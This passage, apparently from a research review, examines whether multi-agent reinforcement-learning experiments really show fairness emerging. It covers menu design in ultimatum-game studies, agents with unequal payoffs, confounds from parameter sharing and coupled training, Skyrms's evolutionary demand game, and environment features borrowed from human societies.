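Zhang and colleagues' figure of 85% even offers for agents rewarded only with money comes from an earlier experiment by the same research group. *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained two selfish learners to play the ultimatum game with each other over a sum of 1. The permitted offers and thresholds were the same: 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The players swapped roles every round, and each kept one table of estimates for proposing and another for responding. The estimates depended on the offer and threshold in the previous round, which gives nine possible situations. A player chose at random in 1% of rounds.

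Zheng and colleagues tried learning rates and discount factors from 0 to 1. They averaged 100 runs at each setting and measured behaviour after 100 million rounds. Even splits dominated when the agents learned slowly and gave future rewards a lot of weight. Agents that learned fast or gave future rewards little weight mostly offered and accepted 0.3.

They then fixed the learning rate at 0.1 and the discount factor at 0.9 and varied the low and high offers. The high offer hardly mattered, and agents chose it less than 5% of the time. The low offer mattered a great deal:

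| Low offer | Share choosing one half | Share choosing the low offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Nearly all | Almost none |
| 0.25 | About 80% | About 20% |
| 0.45 | About half | About half |

The study attributes the result to two phases. During roughly the first 60,000 rounds, the agents abandon whatever prevents deals. A responder that insists on 0.8 rejects most offers and earns little, so it stops insisting. Proposers then have no reason to offer 0.8. The pairing of a low offer with a demand for half also disappears, because it never produces a deal.

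Three pairings survive this phase. In the first, the proposer offers half to a responder that would have accepted less, and it soon learns to offer less. In the second, the proposer makes a low offer and the responder accepts it. In the third, the proposer offers half and the responder accepts nothing less. A responder in the second pairing that values future rewards sometimes tries rejecting anything below half. If the proposer responds by offering half, the pair settles at the even split. If it doesn't, the responder goes back to accepting the low offer. Once a pair has settled on either outcome, random exploration rarely changes it. A figure such as 80% therefore mostly reflects how many pairs ended up at the even split, rather than how often any single pair switches between the two outcomes.

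The result held when the experimenters assigned the roles at random or fixed them permanently, and with offers of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, though over a narrower range of learning settings. It also held for 50 players in a line, each playing with two neighbours. The fixed-role check is the most important because, when players take turns, a pair that always offers and accepts 0.3 also shares equally in the long run, since each player gets 0.7 in one round and 0.3 in the next.

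Zheng and colleagues conclude that "exogenous factors are not needed" to explain fairness.

### The fair offer was also the middle offer

In all of these experiments, the middle option was exactly one half, because the low offer was defined as below half and the high offer as above it. The hypotheses "the fair option wins" and "the middle option wins" therefore predict the same results, and repeating the experiments with the same options could not distinguish them.

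There is a simple reason to expect the middle option to do well. At the start the agents choose more or less at random, so each threshold is about equally common. A proposer's average earnings are then:

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1/3 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

The middle offer, 0.5, is the proposer's best choice from the beginning. A middle offer of 0.4 would earn 0.40, and one of 0.6 would earn 0.27. Any value up to 0.65 would still earn more than the other two offers. The middle offer does well here because it is a compromise between keeping more and getting a deal, and an unequal compromise would also work.

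The later phase can be checked in the same way, using a formula from the study's own appendix. Zheng and colleagues ask when a proposer that has settled on the low offer will switch to the middle one after a responder holds out. They compare the proposer's long-run estimates for the two offers after one refusal. The low offer pays the proposer $1-l$ per round and the middle offer pays $1-m$. One refusal is enough to make the low offer look worse if the learning rate is above

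$$\alpha^* = \frac{(1-l)-(1-m)}{(1-l)-\gamma(1-m)} = \frac{m-l}{1-l-\gamma(1-m)}$$

For $l = 0.3$ and $m = 0.5$ this becomes $0.2/(0.7 - 0.5\gamma)$, which the study compares with its simulations. The two agree well except when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

The general formula gives one half no special role. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the boundary is 0.29 for a middle offer of 0.4, 0.50 for a middle offer of 0.5, and 0.65 for a middle offer of 0.6. It rises smoothly as the middle offer becomes more generous, because conceding reduces the proposer's payoff more, and it has no kink or peak at the even split. The relevant quantity is the gap between the middle offer and the low one, which is also consistent with the effect of the low offer. With a middle offer of 0.5, a responder that gets the proposer to concede gains 0.4 per round when the low offer is 0.1, but only 0.05 when the low offer is 0.45.

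This is only a prediction, so it doesn't refute the study. The formula covers only the proposer, and Zheng and colleagues found that the same approach fails for the responder, so the simulations might still favour one half for a reason not captured by the formula. This would be easy to test because their code is public. An experimenter could keep the low offer at 0.3 and the high one at 0.8, move the middle offer from 0.35 to 0.75 in small steps, and do 100 runs at each step. If agents are drawn to equality, their use of the middle offer should peak at 0.5. If the result depends on which offers are available, use of the middle offer should change smoothly, and many pairs should settle on 0.4 or 0.6.

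Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the coarse menu as a limitation, and three-option menus are common in experiments with people. They also note that their agents resemble people in mostly rejecting offers below 20% and mostly accepting offers of 45–50%. But the agents only ever chose between one low offer and an equal split, whereas a person who rejects 20% of a sum usually isn't choosing from a menu where the next offer is 50%.

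### Other menus and later experiments

Studies before and after this one have also given agents a very short list of offers that includes one half. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a test that let agents offer only 50/50 or 90/10. They started with the selfish offer and moved towards the even one to make acceptance more likely, and by the final round they were choosing 50/50 about 53% of the time. Because 70/30 was not an option, an agent could make a more generous offer than 90/10 only by offering half. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) also gives proposers two options, a low offer and a high one that it labels fair.

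The review by Zheng and colleagues describes a finer version, a 2025 model by Wu and colleagues in which players on a grid raise, lower or keep their current offers and thresholds, so no fixed menu singles out one half. Fairness was higher than when players copied successful neighbours. However, it increased when two settings that control the size of the adjustments were out of balance, and the designer chooses those settings. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) lets two players demand any whole number of units from 1 to one less than the total, and both get nothing if their demands exceed the total when added together. This range of demands also avoids singling out one half, but the players have identical roles, so selfish bargaining also predicts an even split.

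Repeated play doesn't solve it either. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, study a game with one high and one low offer, where each player's move depends on the other's last move. They set the high offer $h$ to one half on the grounds that offering more or less would be unfair. Then they ask whether a population with fair habits can resist a few unfair newcomers. For one such population, in which both sides start high and then copy each other's last move, the answer is yes if the probability of another round is below

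$$\delta_c = \frac{1-h}{1-l}$$

With a high offer of 0.5 and a low offer of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.53. But the derivation requires only that $h$ be larger than $l$. A population that gave responders 70% would pass the same test if the probability of another round were below about 0.32, and one that gave them 40% would pass below about 0.63. Again, the formula does not favour an equal split, which counts as fair in this model because the modellers labelled it that way.

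In the same study's longer simulations, with strong selection, fairness declined as another round became more likely. A responder that matches its partner's last offer starts by demanding half but then accepts a stingy proposer's low offers, so the proposer gains more the longer the game lasts. Patient Q-learners, by contrast, became fairer because responders could learn to hold out for better offers. Whether a longer game makes agents fairer therefore depends on which strategies the designer makes available.

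The result also depends on what the agents can see. Zhang and colleagues ran another version of their experiment with the same menu, but the proposer remembered only its own last offer and no longer saw the responder's threshold. When money was the agents' only objective, fairness vanished and both sides settled on the low offer. So even with the equal split in the middle of the menu, the result required a proposer that could see the responder's threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no outside factor is needed, since the designer decides what the proposer sees.

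### What unequal agents do

Experiments with unequal players are rarer, and the clearest one is about companies rather than fairness. In *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025), two independent Q-learners each run a firm and decide how much to produce. The price falls as total production rises, so both firms can earn more by producing less. The experiment started with equal production costs, then lowered one firm's costs and raised the other's in six steps.

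Theories of bargaining disagree when the firms have unequal costs. With equal costs, each firm would earn 576 under ordinary competition, and every standard solution gives them equal profits. In the most unequal version, competition would give the lower-cost firm 1,764 and the other 36. An equal split would still require both firms to earn the same profit. Under a rival theory, equal relative gains, both profits rise by the same percentage from their competitive levels, which keeps the ratio at 49 to 1.

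Equal relative gains described the results best. The learners produced somewhat more than that rule predicts, but it matched how the division changed as the firms became less alike. So agents that would look fair in the symmetric game divided their profits roughly in line with their bargaining positions when those positions differed. The pattern may depend on the type of competition. Martin and colleagues note that an earlier study where firms set prices instead of quantities implies that the less efficient firm gains relatively more.

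Unequal agents cause a different problem when the designer has put equality into the reward. *Fairness over Equality* illustrates it with a prisoner's dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
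| **First player defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each player still saves a year by defecting, and both still do better if both cooperate. But adding the envy and guilt penalties of inequity aversion to their rewards, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, changes their incentives. When the second player defects, the gap between the two sentences always shrinks by three years, so envy adds $3\alpha$ to its gain from defecting. When the first player defects, the gap grows by three years, so guilt outweighs the year saved if $\beta$ is above one third. The likely result is that the first player cooperates and the second defects. They then serve 3 and 5 years, which is more equal than the 1 and 6 they would serve if both cooperated, but longer in total.

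Similar behaviour appeared in larger games. In one version of Harvest, an apple was worth 1.5 points to five of the agents and 0.5 to the other five. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents were penalised so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. A different equality term, which penalises an agent when the ratio of others' earnings to its own differs from one, led the low-reward agents to aim their beams at the high-reward ones. The beam removes its target for 25 steps, which narrows the gap in earnings and so reduces the attacker's penalty.

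In Coins, a two-player game, each agent gets points for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses points if the coin was its colour. Agents cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. When one agent earned three times as many points per coin as the other, learners without a social term picked up coins of both colours and averaged about zero points. Inequity aversion helped somewhat, but the agent that earned more per coin still had trouble learning to cooperate.

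The proposed correction compares how well each agent is doing by its own standards. It takes the fading total of an agent's earnings and places it between the lowest and highest values that the agent has reached so far:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{current total} - \text{lowest total}}{\text{highest total} - \text{lowest total}}$$

Applying the same idea to the prisoners puts both at 0.67 when they cooperate. If one defects on a cooperator, the defector is at 1 and the cooperator at 0, whichever of them has the previous conviction, so guilt falls on the defector. Each corrected agent also had its own weight on the social term, which was higher for agents with an advantage, and learned about others' earnings only from agents it could see. Over ten trials, both agents in Coins learned to collect only their own coins, and in Harvest the targeted attacks disappeared. The comparison tests all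 three changes together, so it doesn't show how much the rescaling contributed.

The correction makes the agents behave better, but it doesn't improve the test for discovered fairness, because the designers supplied the new standard just as they had supplied the old one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* makes the general point that choosing between Nash's product and equal rescaled gains means choosing an axiom. The experiments do give testers a set of games in which equal earnings and cooperation do not always occur together, so a measure of one can't be mistaken for a measure of the other.

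### Choosing the menu and the payoffs

The easiest improvement is to change the menu. A menu with many options, such as every multiple of 5 from 0 to 100, gives half only a small advantage, but it also makes learning much slower. If agents remember the last round, each one's table has 27 entries per role with three options and 9,261 with 21. Agents that explore 1% of the time will take far longer to fill in the larger table, so those that fail to split evenly may not have finished learning. Using several short, off-centre menus avoids this problem. One could offer 20, 40 and 80, another 20, 60 and 80, and a third could have half at the top or bottom of the list. If agents settle on the middle item each time, this shows a preference for middle items.

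Unequal outside options should come next because they directly test the main selfish explanation. Under the Nash solution, the first player's share rises by half a unit for every unit of advantage in its outside option, while under a rule of equal shares it doesn't change. If one player's outside option is 0, 20 or 40 and the other's is 0, the selfish prediction for the first player's share is 50, 60 or 70. Results are much less likely to match all three values by accident than to match a single 50. The experimenter should also swap which player has the better outside option and which proposes, since the first mover in a bargaining game can have an advantage that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes "no amount of training removes". Discount factors should stay equal in these runs and be varied in a separate set.

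Unequal productivity raises the separate question of whether an agent that contributes more gets more. Suppose one agent produces 70 units and the other 30, but both get nothing if they can't agree. Because their outside options are equal, Nash's solution is 50/50, while dividing the units in proportion to contribution would give 70/30. If each agent could keep part of its own output when bargaining failed, productivity would also change the outside options, and the experimenter couldn't tell which had affected the split. The experimenter should therefore vary productivity and outside options independently.

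The strongest protection is to draw the payoffs at random for each episode and show them to the agents. If the total varies between 60 and 140, an offer of 50 is sometimes more than half and sometimes barely more than a third, so a habit of offering 50 no longer looks like fairness. The experimenter can keep some combinations of totals and outside options out of training and use them only in the test. Random draws also prevent a designer from picking, even unintentionally, the one set of payoffs in which fairness appears. However, the experimenter must randomise only the game's own payoffs. Baker randomised how much of each other's rewards the agents received, which gave them a direct incentive to cooperate.

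## Keeping the agents separate during training

Even when agents earn only the game's own points and the payoffs favour no particular split, the way the experimenter trained them can make them look fair. The main risk is parameter sharing, in which one set of network weights controls several agents. A study that describes five agents learning to live together may use a single network to control all five.

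Sharing between agents can affect the result in two ways, which can occur separately. Agents with the same network behave alike, so they get the same average reward even if the network is completely greedy. In some training methods the agents are also coupled, so that a change in one agent's behaviour changes its partner's at the same time. Cooperating then increases an agent's reward when it wouldn't with a partner that wasn't coupled to it.

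### Why engineers share parameters

Engineers share parameters mostly to save time. When five agents share one network, it gets five times as much experience per game as each agent would collect alone. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine training algorithms on 25 tasks, with and without sharing. Sharing raised the average score in every family of tasks except simple payoff tables, and helped most where rewards were rare. The differences in average score were too small to be conclusive, but some algorithms improved a lot on particular tasks.

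In *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) trace the practice to 1993 and call it a popular baseline. It was harmless in Papoudakis and colleagues' tasks, because all the agents received identical rewards and the researchers weren't testing whether the agents would treat each other well. It becomes a confound when someone uses the same code to test whether selfish agents become fair.

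### Equal outcomes from identical agents

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, prove that identical agents with identical policies earn the same on average. They call a team fair if knowing which agent you are looking at tells you nothing about what it will earn:

$$I(R; Z) = 0$$

Here $R$ is the list of the agents' rewards, $Z$ is their identities, and $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are statistically independent.

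The proof imagines swapping the agents around. Let $s$ be the state of the game, $\pi(s)$ the actions that all the agents take in it, and $\sigma$ an operation that makes some of the agents trade places. If every agent uses the same weights, trading places simply trades their actions:

$$\pi(\sigma \cdot s) = \sigma \cdot \pi(s)$$

If the agents' bodies are also identical, the world responds to the swapped actions just as it did before, with the names exchanged. And if the swapped starting position is as likely as the original one, every possible game is exactly as likely as its mirror image. A game in which the first agent earns 50 and the second earns nothing is as likely as the reverse:

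$$P(R = r) = P(R = \sigma \cdot r)$$

This argument holds whatever the agents are trying to do. Suppose one network controls two agents that start in random places, and both have learned to run to the only pile of apples and take everything. Whichever agent starts closer gets the whole pile, but over many games each gets half the apples. Or suppose one network plays both sides of the ultimatum game, with the roles assigned at random, and always offers one coin out of ten. Each player still averages five coins.

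The theorem holds only if the agents are the same in everything that affects their performance, such as top speed, and their positions and starting points are interchangeable. The shared network's input must also not reveal which agent it is controlling, and this condition often fails. Papoudakis and colleagues gave their shared networks an identity tag, a string of zeros with a single one marking the agent. Terry and colleagues prove that with such a tag one network can represent any collection of separate policies, following policy $\pi_1$ when given tag 1 and $\pi_2$ when given tag 2. So a reader needs the description of the network's input, not just the statement that the agents share parameters, to tell whether equality was guaranteed.

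Grupen and colleagues tested the effect with three pursuers chasing an evader that followed a fixed rule for moving away from them. A capture earned 50 points, each step without one cost 0.1, and every pursuer received the sum of the team's rewards. Over 125,000 training episodes, the pursuers' top speed fell from 1.2 times the evader's to 0.4 times. With separate networks, two pursuers learned to herd the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. The designers hadn't chosen which pursuer would get this role. With tied networks, the pursuers shared the captures about evenly.

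The tied pursuers had the same reward as the separate ones, so their equality came from the tie. Once the pursuers' speed fell below about 0.9, the tied team also caught the evader much less often, because herding requires different agents to do different things. The separate pursuers weren't exploiting anyone, though. Every capture rewarded all three, so the uneven captures were closer to a division of labour than to an injustice.

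Grupen and colleagues also tried a looser constraint, in which each pursuer kept its own network but was penalized for choosing a different heading from its teammates in the same situation. This spread captures more evenly among the pursuers, with little or no loss of performance while their speed was at least 0.8. The penalty refers only to the other agents' actions, so someone who searched the training code for terms involving other agents' rewards would miss it.

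### How coupling turns defection into cooperation

Coupling between the agents during training can explain cooperation, but symmetry can't, because two copies of a network that always defects are also symmetric. The prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to show how coupling can produce cooperation.

Let $p$ be the probability that the first player cooperates and $q$ the probability that the second does. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when one exploits the other), the first player's expected payoff is

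$$V_1 = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p + 4q - pq$$

Training adjusts $p$ in whichever direction raises $V_1$. An agent that controls only its own behaviour treats $q$ as fixed, so the relevant slope is

$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial p} = -1 - q$$

This slope is negative for every value of $q$. Cooperating more always lowers the agent's payoff, so training lowers $p$ until the agent always defects. The second player's slope has the same form, so it also learns to defect, and each player receives 1.

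Now suppose that both players are copies of one policy, so that $q$ always equals $p$, and that the training method takes this into account. The payoff becomes $1 + 3p - p^2$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left(1 + 3p - p^2\right) = 3 - 2p$$

This is positive for every value of $p$, so training raises $p$ until both copies always cooperate. If both cooperate half the time, the separate agent's slope is −1.5 and the coupled agent's is +2. The difference of 3.5 is the rate at which the first player's payoff rises as its partner becomes more cooperative. The coupled agent gets full credit for that gain, while the separate agent gets none because it can't make its partner more cooperative.

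Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) prove in *Best Response Shaping* that, in any symmetric game, training a policy against its own copy, with the update passing through both copies, has the same effect as rewarding each agent with the sum of both players' points. This is because two copies in symmetric positions have the same expected score, so raising one player's score is the same as raising half the total. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the two players' payoffs add up to $2 + 3p + 3q - 2pq$, whose slope in $p$ is $3 - 2q$. At $q = p$ this is $3 - 2p$, the same slope as when the update passes through both copies.

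So a coupled agent is in effect a utilitarian one. The moral-reward experiments described earlier explicitly rewarded agents with the sum of both players' points. With coupled agents, an audit of the reward function would find only each agent's own points, because the partner's points enter through the update rule.

Aghajohari and colleagues use the effect deliberately. They train an agent mainly against an opponent that approximates the best reply to it, and add a self-play step so that the agent will also cooperate with itself. Without that step, agents in a six-round prisoner's dilemma learned to defect first and then copy the other player's last move, and agents in Coins didn't cooperate with themselves. In the published pseudocode, the self-play step uses the first player's return to adjust the probabilities of both players' actions, which is the feature to look for in other people's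 code.

A programming mistake can have a similar effect. If two copies observe the same thing and draw the same random numbers when they explore, they always choose the same action. Cooperating then earns 3 points and defecting earns 1, so even a learner that uses only its own points will learn to cooperate.

The effect of coupling on how resources are divided depends on the game. If one network plays both roles in the ultimatum game equally often, it earns an average of half the sum per deal, whatever the offer. Coupled training then favours reaching a deal but does not favour any particular split. In the earlier demand game, both players name a share and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Against its copy, a policy that demands two thirds earns nothing, one that demands a third earns a third, and one that demands half earns half, so coupling leads directly to the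 equal split.

### Which training methods couple the agents

Many studies share weights without coupling the agents in this way. Usually, the program calculates an adjustment to each agent's actions from that agent's own points, then adds the adjustments together. In the prisoner's dilemma both adjustments make defection more likely, so the shared network learns to defect.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this from nine larger games. Its main training curves for IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation), a standard method, come from agents that share a network. With individual rewards the agents mostly behaved selfishly, and with a common reward they did much better as a group. In Clean Up, the suite's version of Cleanup, the group's return was 0 with individual rewards and about 970 with a common one. In the open version of Harvest, it rose from 67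 with individual rewards to 420 with a common one.

Partly shared rewards can also produce cooperation. In Clean Up, the return rose from 0 to about 1,260 when another agent's point was worth a quarter as much to an agent as its own. This was higher than the return with a common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that a fully common reward makes it harder for agents to tell which of their actions led to reward. In a test of discovered fairness, a small leak of other agents' rewards into an agent's training could therefore produce most of the cooperation.

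The methods compare as follows, for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma:

| Training method | Points that adjust an agent's actions | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, individual rewards | Its own | Defection |
| Shared network, individual rewards | Its own | Defection |
| One policy, updated through both copies | One player's, applied to both players' actions | Cooperation |
| Shared or separate networks, common reward | Everyone's | Cooperation |
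| Value decomposition | The team's | Cooperation |
| Centralised critic | Its own or the team's | Depends on which |

Value decomposition methods train agents on a single reward for the whole team. The simplest, VDN, adds up the agents' separate estimates of how good their actions are and trains the sum to predict the team's reward. QMIX replaces the addition with a learned formula. Both methods build in concern for the team, although VDN still did badly in the harder of Guo and colleagues' games.

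A centralised critic is an extra network used only during training. It sees what all the agents observe, and in some methods what they all do, and estimates the points to come. MADDPG and MAPPO are common examples. If the critic predicts one agent's own points, it makes that agent's learning steadier without rewarding it for the others' success. If it predicts the team's points, it shares rewards indirectly. Either way, the agents are no longer independent learners, because each one's training uses information from the others. Papers often name the algorithm without making clear what the critic was trained to predict, so a reader has to find out.

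Evolutionary search, which copies and mutates policies, also couples the agents if it scores each policy by how well it does against a copy of itself. Each mutation then changes both players at once, so the search favours policies that are good to play against.

Repeated games are harder to classify because selfish players with memory have their own reasons to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners in self-play can learn win-stay, lose-shift. But two selfish players with memory can also sustain that strategy. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, described earlier, such learners spent most of their time on cooperative strategies under some payoffs and learning settings. Cooperation in self-play could therefore come from coupling or from ordinary self-interest, and only a run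 with separate agents can distinguish the two.

### When a shared network cooperates less

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) reports a case where sharing a policy seems to make agents less cooperative. If agents that share a policy fail to cooperate, the sharing itself may therefore be the cause.

Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave each 0. An agent that defected against a cooperator got $1 + D$ and the cooperator got $-D$, with $D$ between 0.1 and 0.4. A single network controlled all 900 agents. Its only inputs were the agent's last move and its neighbours' last moves, and it learned from each agent's own payoff. Training lasted 95,000 steps, followed by 5,000 steps of testing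 with learning switched off. They averaged every result over 30 seeds.

When the agents explored little during training, they cooperated often. Cooperation fell steadily as exploration increased, and it fell furthest when the reward for exploiting others was high. The network settled on stable estimates that barely distinguished the two actions. Weng and Lee argue that a single network can't reconcile the experiences of 900 agents, partly because the same observation means different things at different stages. Four cooperating neighbours might be reliable partners or defectors who happened to explore. When the network also received the current level of exploration and the progress of training, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased.

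To test whether sharing was responsible, Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. For each level of exploration, they looked for the largest $D$ at which cooperation stayed above a set threshold. This value fell steadily as exploration increased when there was one network, but with ten networks it fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered.

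Different set levels weaken the comparison. The level was 55% cooperation for the single network, but Weng and Lee lowered it to 15% for the ten networks because those agents cooperated much less overall. Using ten networks therefore restored the trend but not the amount of cooperation, so the results don't show that separate agents would cooperate more. Even 55% is only slightly above the 50% expected from an agent that valued both actions equally. The experiment also had no condition in which all 900 agents learned separately.

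Still, it is enough to show that an experimenter can't correct a result from a shared network just by discounting it for the help that sharing gave, because sharing may have hurt instead.

Weng and Lee's agents also shared a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the program samples for training. The buffer held 90,000 entries, so with 900 agents each adding one per step, it covered only the last 100 steps. Agents can share a buffer even when their networks are separate, and each then learns from what happened to the others as if it had happened to itself. This makes the agents more alike, which brings back some of the symmetry that separate networks were supposed to remove, though it doesn't make an agent care about the others' points. It also means that ten agents that come to behave fairly can't be counted as ten independent discoveries of fairness.

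### An older version of the problem

Philosophers had a similar argument in the 1990s about models without neural networks. Brian Skyrms proposed that our sense of justice might have evolved in the demand game, in which players divide a cake. In the simplest version, each player always demands the same share, either a third, a half or two thirds, and players who get more cake have more offspring.

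If players meet at random, the population can end up in either of two stable states. Everyone may demand half, or half of the players may be modest (demanding a third) and half greedy (demanding two thirds). Skyrms then made players more likely to meet their own kind. If $P(S)$ is the proportion of players using strategy $S$, the chance that one of them meets another is

$$P(S \mid S) = P(S) + e\,(1 - P(S))$$

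where $e$ is 0 for random meetings and 1 if players only ever meet their own kind. At $e = 0.2$ the unequal outcome virtually disappears, and almost every mixed population ends up demanding half.

A short calculation shows why so little correlation is enough. In the unequal state, modest players always get a third. The greedy ones must average the same, so they must meet a modest player half the time. A lone newcomer that demands half also meets a modest player half the time, so it averages a quarter and dies out. With correlation, a few such newcomers meet each other with probability $e$ and a modest player with probability one half, so they average

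$$\frac{1}{2}\left(e + \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

This is more than a third once $e$ is above one sixth, and from there the fair players can take over.

D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, objected that Skyrms had given little reason to expect players to meet their own kind. Fair players benefit from finding each other, but modest players get a third from anyone, so they have no reason to be choosy, and greedy players should avoid each other. When D'Arms and colleagues let only the fair players seek out their own kind, with $e$ again at 0.2, the unequal outcome returned. By the same calculation, the newcomers now average $(1 + e)/4$, which exceeds a third only if $e$ is above one third. When greedy players also avoided each other, the range of starting populations that led to the unequal outcome grew by about 67%.

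D'Arms and colleagues accept that people who behave alike might tend to meet each other where they learn their habits from parents and neighbours. But they object that Skyrms also wanted to explain the behaviour of rational players who choose their own strategies, and that the assumption has no such support for those players. The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander replied with a model in which players have positions in space. Players who imitate their neighbours can come to resemble the people they meet, so the modeller doesn't have to assume this correlation, but still chooses who lives next to whom.

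A policy that trains only against its own copy is the extreme case, with $e = 1$. It meets a greedy player only when it is greedy itself. Skyrms stated the correlation as part of the model and varied it, but in a machine learning paper it may be only a setting in the code.

### Checking that the agents are separate

The basic remedy is to give each agent its own weights, buffer and stream of random numbers, start the networks from different seeds, and train each one only on its own experience and points. The apple gatherers in Leibo and colleagues' study and the ultimatum players in Zheng and colleagues' study learned separately, so parameter sharing can't explain those results, though other factors might.

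If a study shared parameters between agents, an experimenter can measure the effect by training four versions, combining shared or separate networks with individual or common rewards. If agents with individual rewards earn equal amounts with a shared network but unequal amounts with separate ones, symmetry likely explains the equal earnings. If cooperation appears only with a common reward, the concern for others came from that reward. If the study's code updates one policy through both copies, the experimenter also needs a fifth version that uses this update, to compare with the shared network trained on individual rewards.

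Separate networks also need more training. With five agents, a shared network trains on five times as much experience per episode as each separate one, so separate networks should get about five times as many episodes before a comparison. Otherwise they may seem less fair only because they have learned less. The extra training takes less time than it used to. Guo and colleagues' software runs a billion steps of Coins in under three hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 150 hours or more for an older version of the game.

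#### Play against strangers

Separate agents that train together can still adapt to each other so closely that their fairness works only within the group. For example, the landmark agents described earlier coordinated badly with newcomers. To check for this, an experimenter can train two agents in each of ten independent runs, then pair the first agent from every run with the second agent from every other run. That gives 90 pairs of agents that never trained together to compare with the ten original pairs, though the evidence still comes from only ten runs.

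If agents that trained separately divide things as evenly as training partners do, the behaviour doesn't depend on an arrangement private to one pair. If they don't, their conventions may clash. For example, two pairs may each have learned to take turns at an apple tree, with the first agent starting in one pair and the second agent starting in the other. If the two starters are paired, both go first and then both wait. This is a different failure from that of an agent that shares with its old partner but takes everything from a new one.

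This test cannot detect agents that cooperate whatever their partner does. Coupled training produces such agents, and they will get on perfectly with similar agents from other runs. The strangers should therefore include some that were trained differently, such as selfish agents from separate networks, and simple programs that always cooperate or always defect. Aghajohari and colleagues tested their agents in this way in Coins. Against themselves the agents averaged 0.33 points, almost the 0.34 that two unconditional cooperators get, so that score alone could not show whether they cooperated unconditionally. Against a program that always defects they averaged −0.11, whereas an unconditional cooperator gets −0.31, so they were withholding some cooperation from a partner that exploited them.

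Training against varied partners changes what the agents learn. In this test, by contrast, the experimenter switches learning off before the agents play with strangers, so that they can't adapt during play.

#### Unequal bodies

The symmetry theorem requires identical bodies, so the most direct way to avoid it is to make the bodies different. One apple gatherer could move twice as fast as the other, see further or start closer to the trees. Having the same policy then no longer guarantees the agents equal earnings, and a greedy network that controls both will usually earn more in the faster body.

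Each agent needs to be able to observe whether it is in the fast body or the slow one. A network that can't tell can't adjust, so its failure to share would be weak evidence about its dispositions. The experimenter should also swap the bodies between agents during training. Otherwise each network learns only one position, and a slow agent that gives way to a fast one might just have learned to avoid pointless races.

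Even when one agent has a faster body, an equal split isn't always evidence of fairness. If apples grow so slowly that both agents spend most of their time waiting, speed is no advantage and the split may be even anyway. It helps to first measure the faster body's advantage by running the same simple greedy program in both bodies and recording how much more the fast one collects. If the fast body collects 70 out of 100 apples under that program but trained agents still divide them 50/50, neither shared weights nor identical bodies can explain the equal split.

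## Deciding which features of human societies to build in

Agents with separate networks and different bodies can still learn fairness from their surroundings, because the experimenter designs those too and usually copies them from human life. Melting Pot, for example, is a collection of more than 50 multi-agent games from DeepMind. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) write in *Melting Pot 2.0* that some of its scenarios come from economists' studies of how communities manage natural resources and pay for public goods, and others from evolutionary biology, game theory and artificial life.

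One game is based on the philosopher David Hume's thought experiment about rowing. Six players race across a river in pairs, eight times, to reach apples on the other side. If both paddle, the boat moves steadily. If one paddles while the other flails an oar, the paddler loses half a point. Players can choose a partner before each race and can see from a distance who is rowing properly. So before any agent has learned anything, the game has repeated meetings, a choice of partners and a visible record of who did their share.

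Each feature that designers borrow makes something easier to learn:

| Feature | What it makes easy to learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A way to punish | Taking too much has a cost | A beam that fines or removes another agent |
| Visible identities | Treating agents according to their past or their group | Rowers who can find a good partner again |
| Visible earnings | Noticing who is ahead | The running totals that inequity-averse agents could see |
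| Reputation | Treating one agent badly changes how others treat you | Berry growers who take on the colour they last planted |
| Repeated meetings | Returning favours and retaliating | Eight races among the same six players |
| A shared resource that selfishness destroys | Restraint | Apple patches that never regrow once stripped |

These features can make cooperation valuable without making it easy for agents to learn. Melting Pot's version of Cleanup has a beam and a shared resource, but only agents that shared rewards during training did significantly better there than agents acting at random. In Coins, none of the agents that Agapiou and colleagues tested learned to cooperate.

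### Worlds that carry a value

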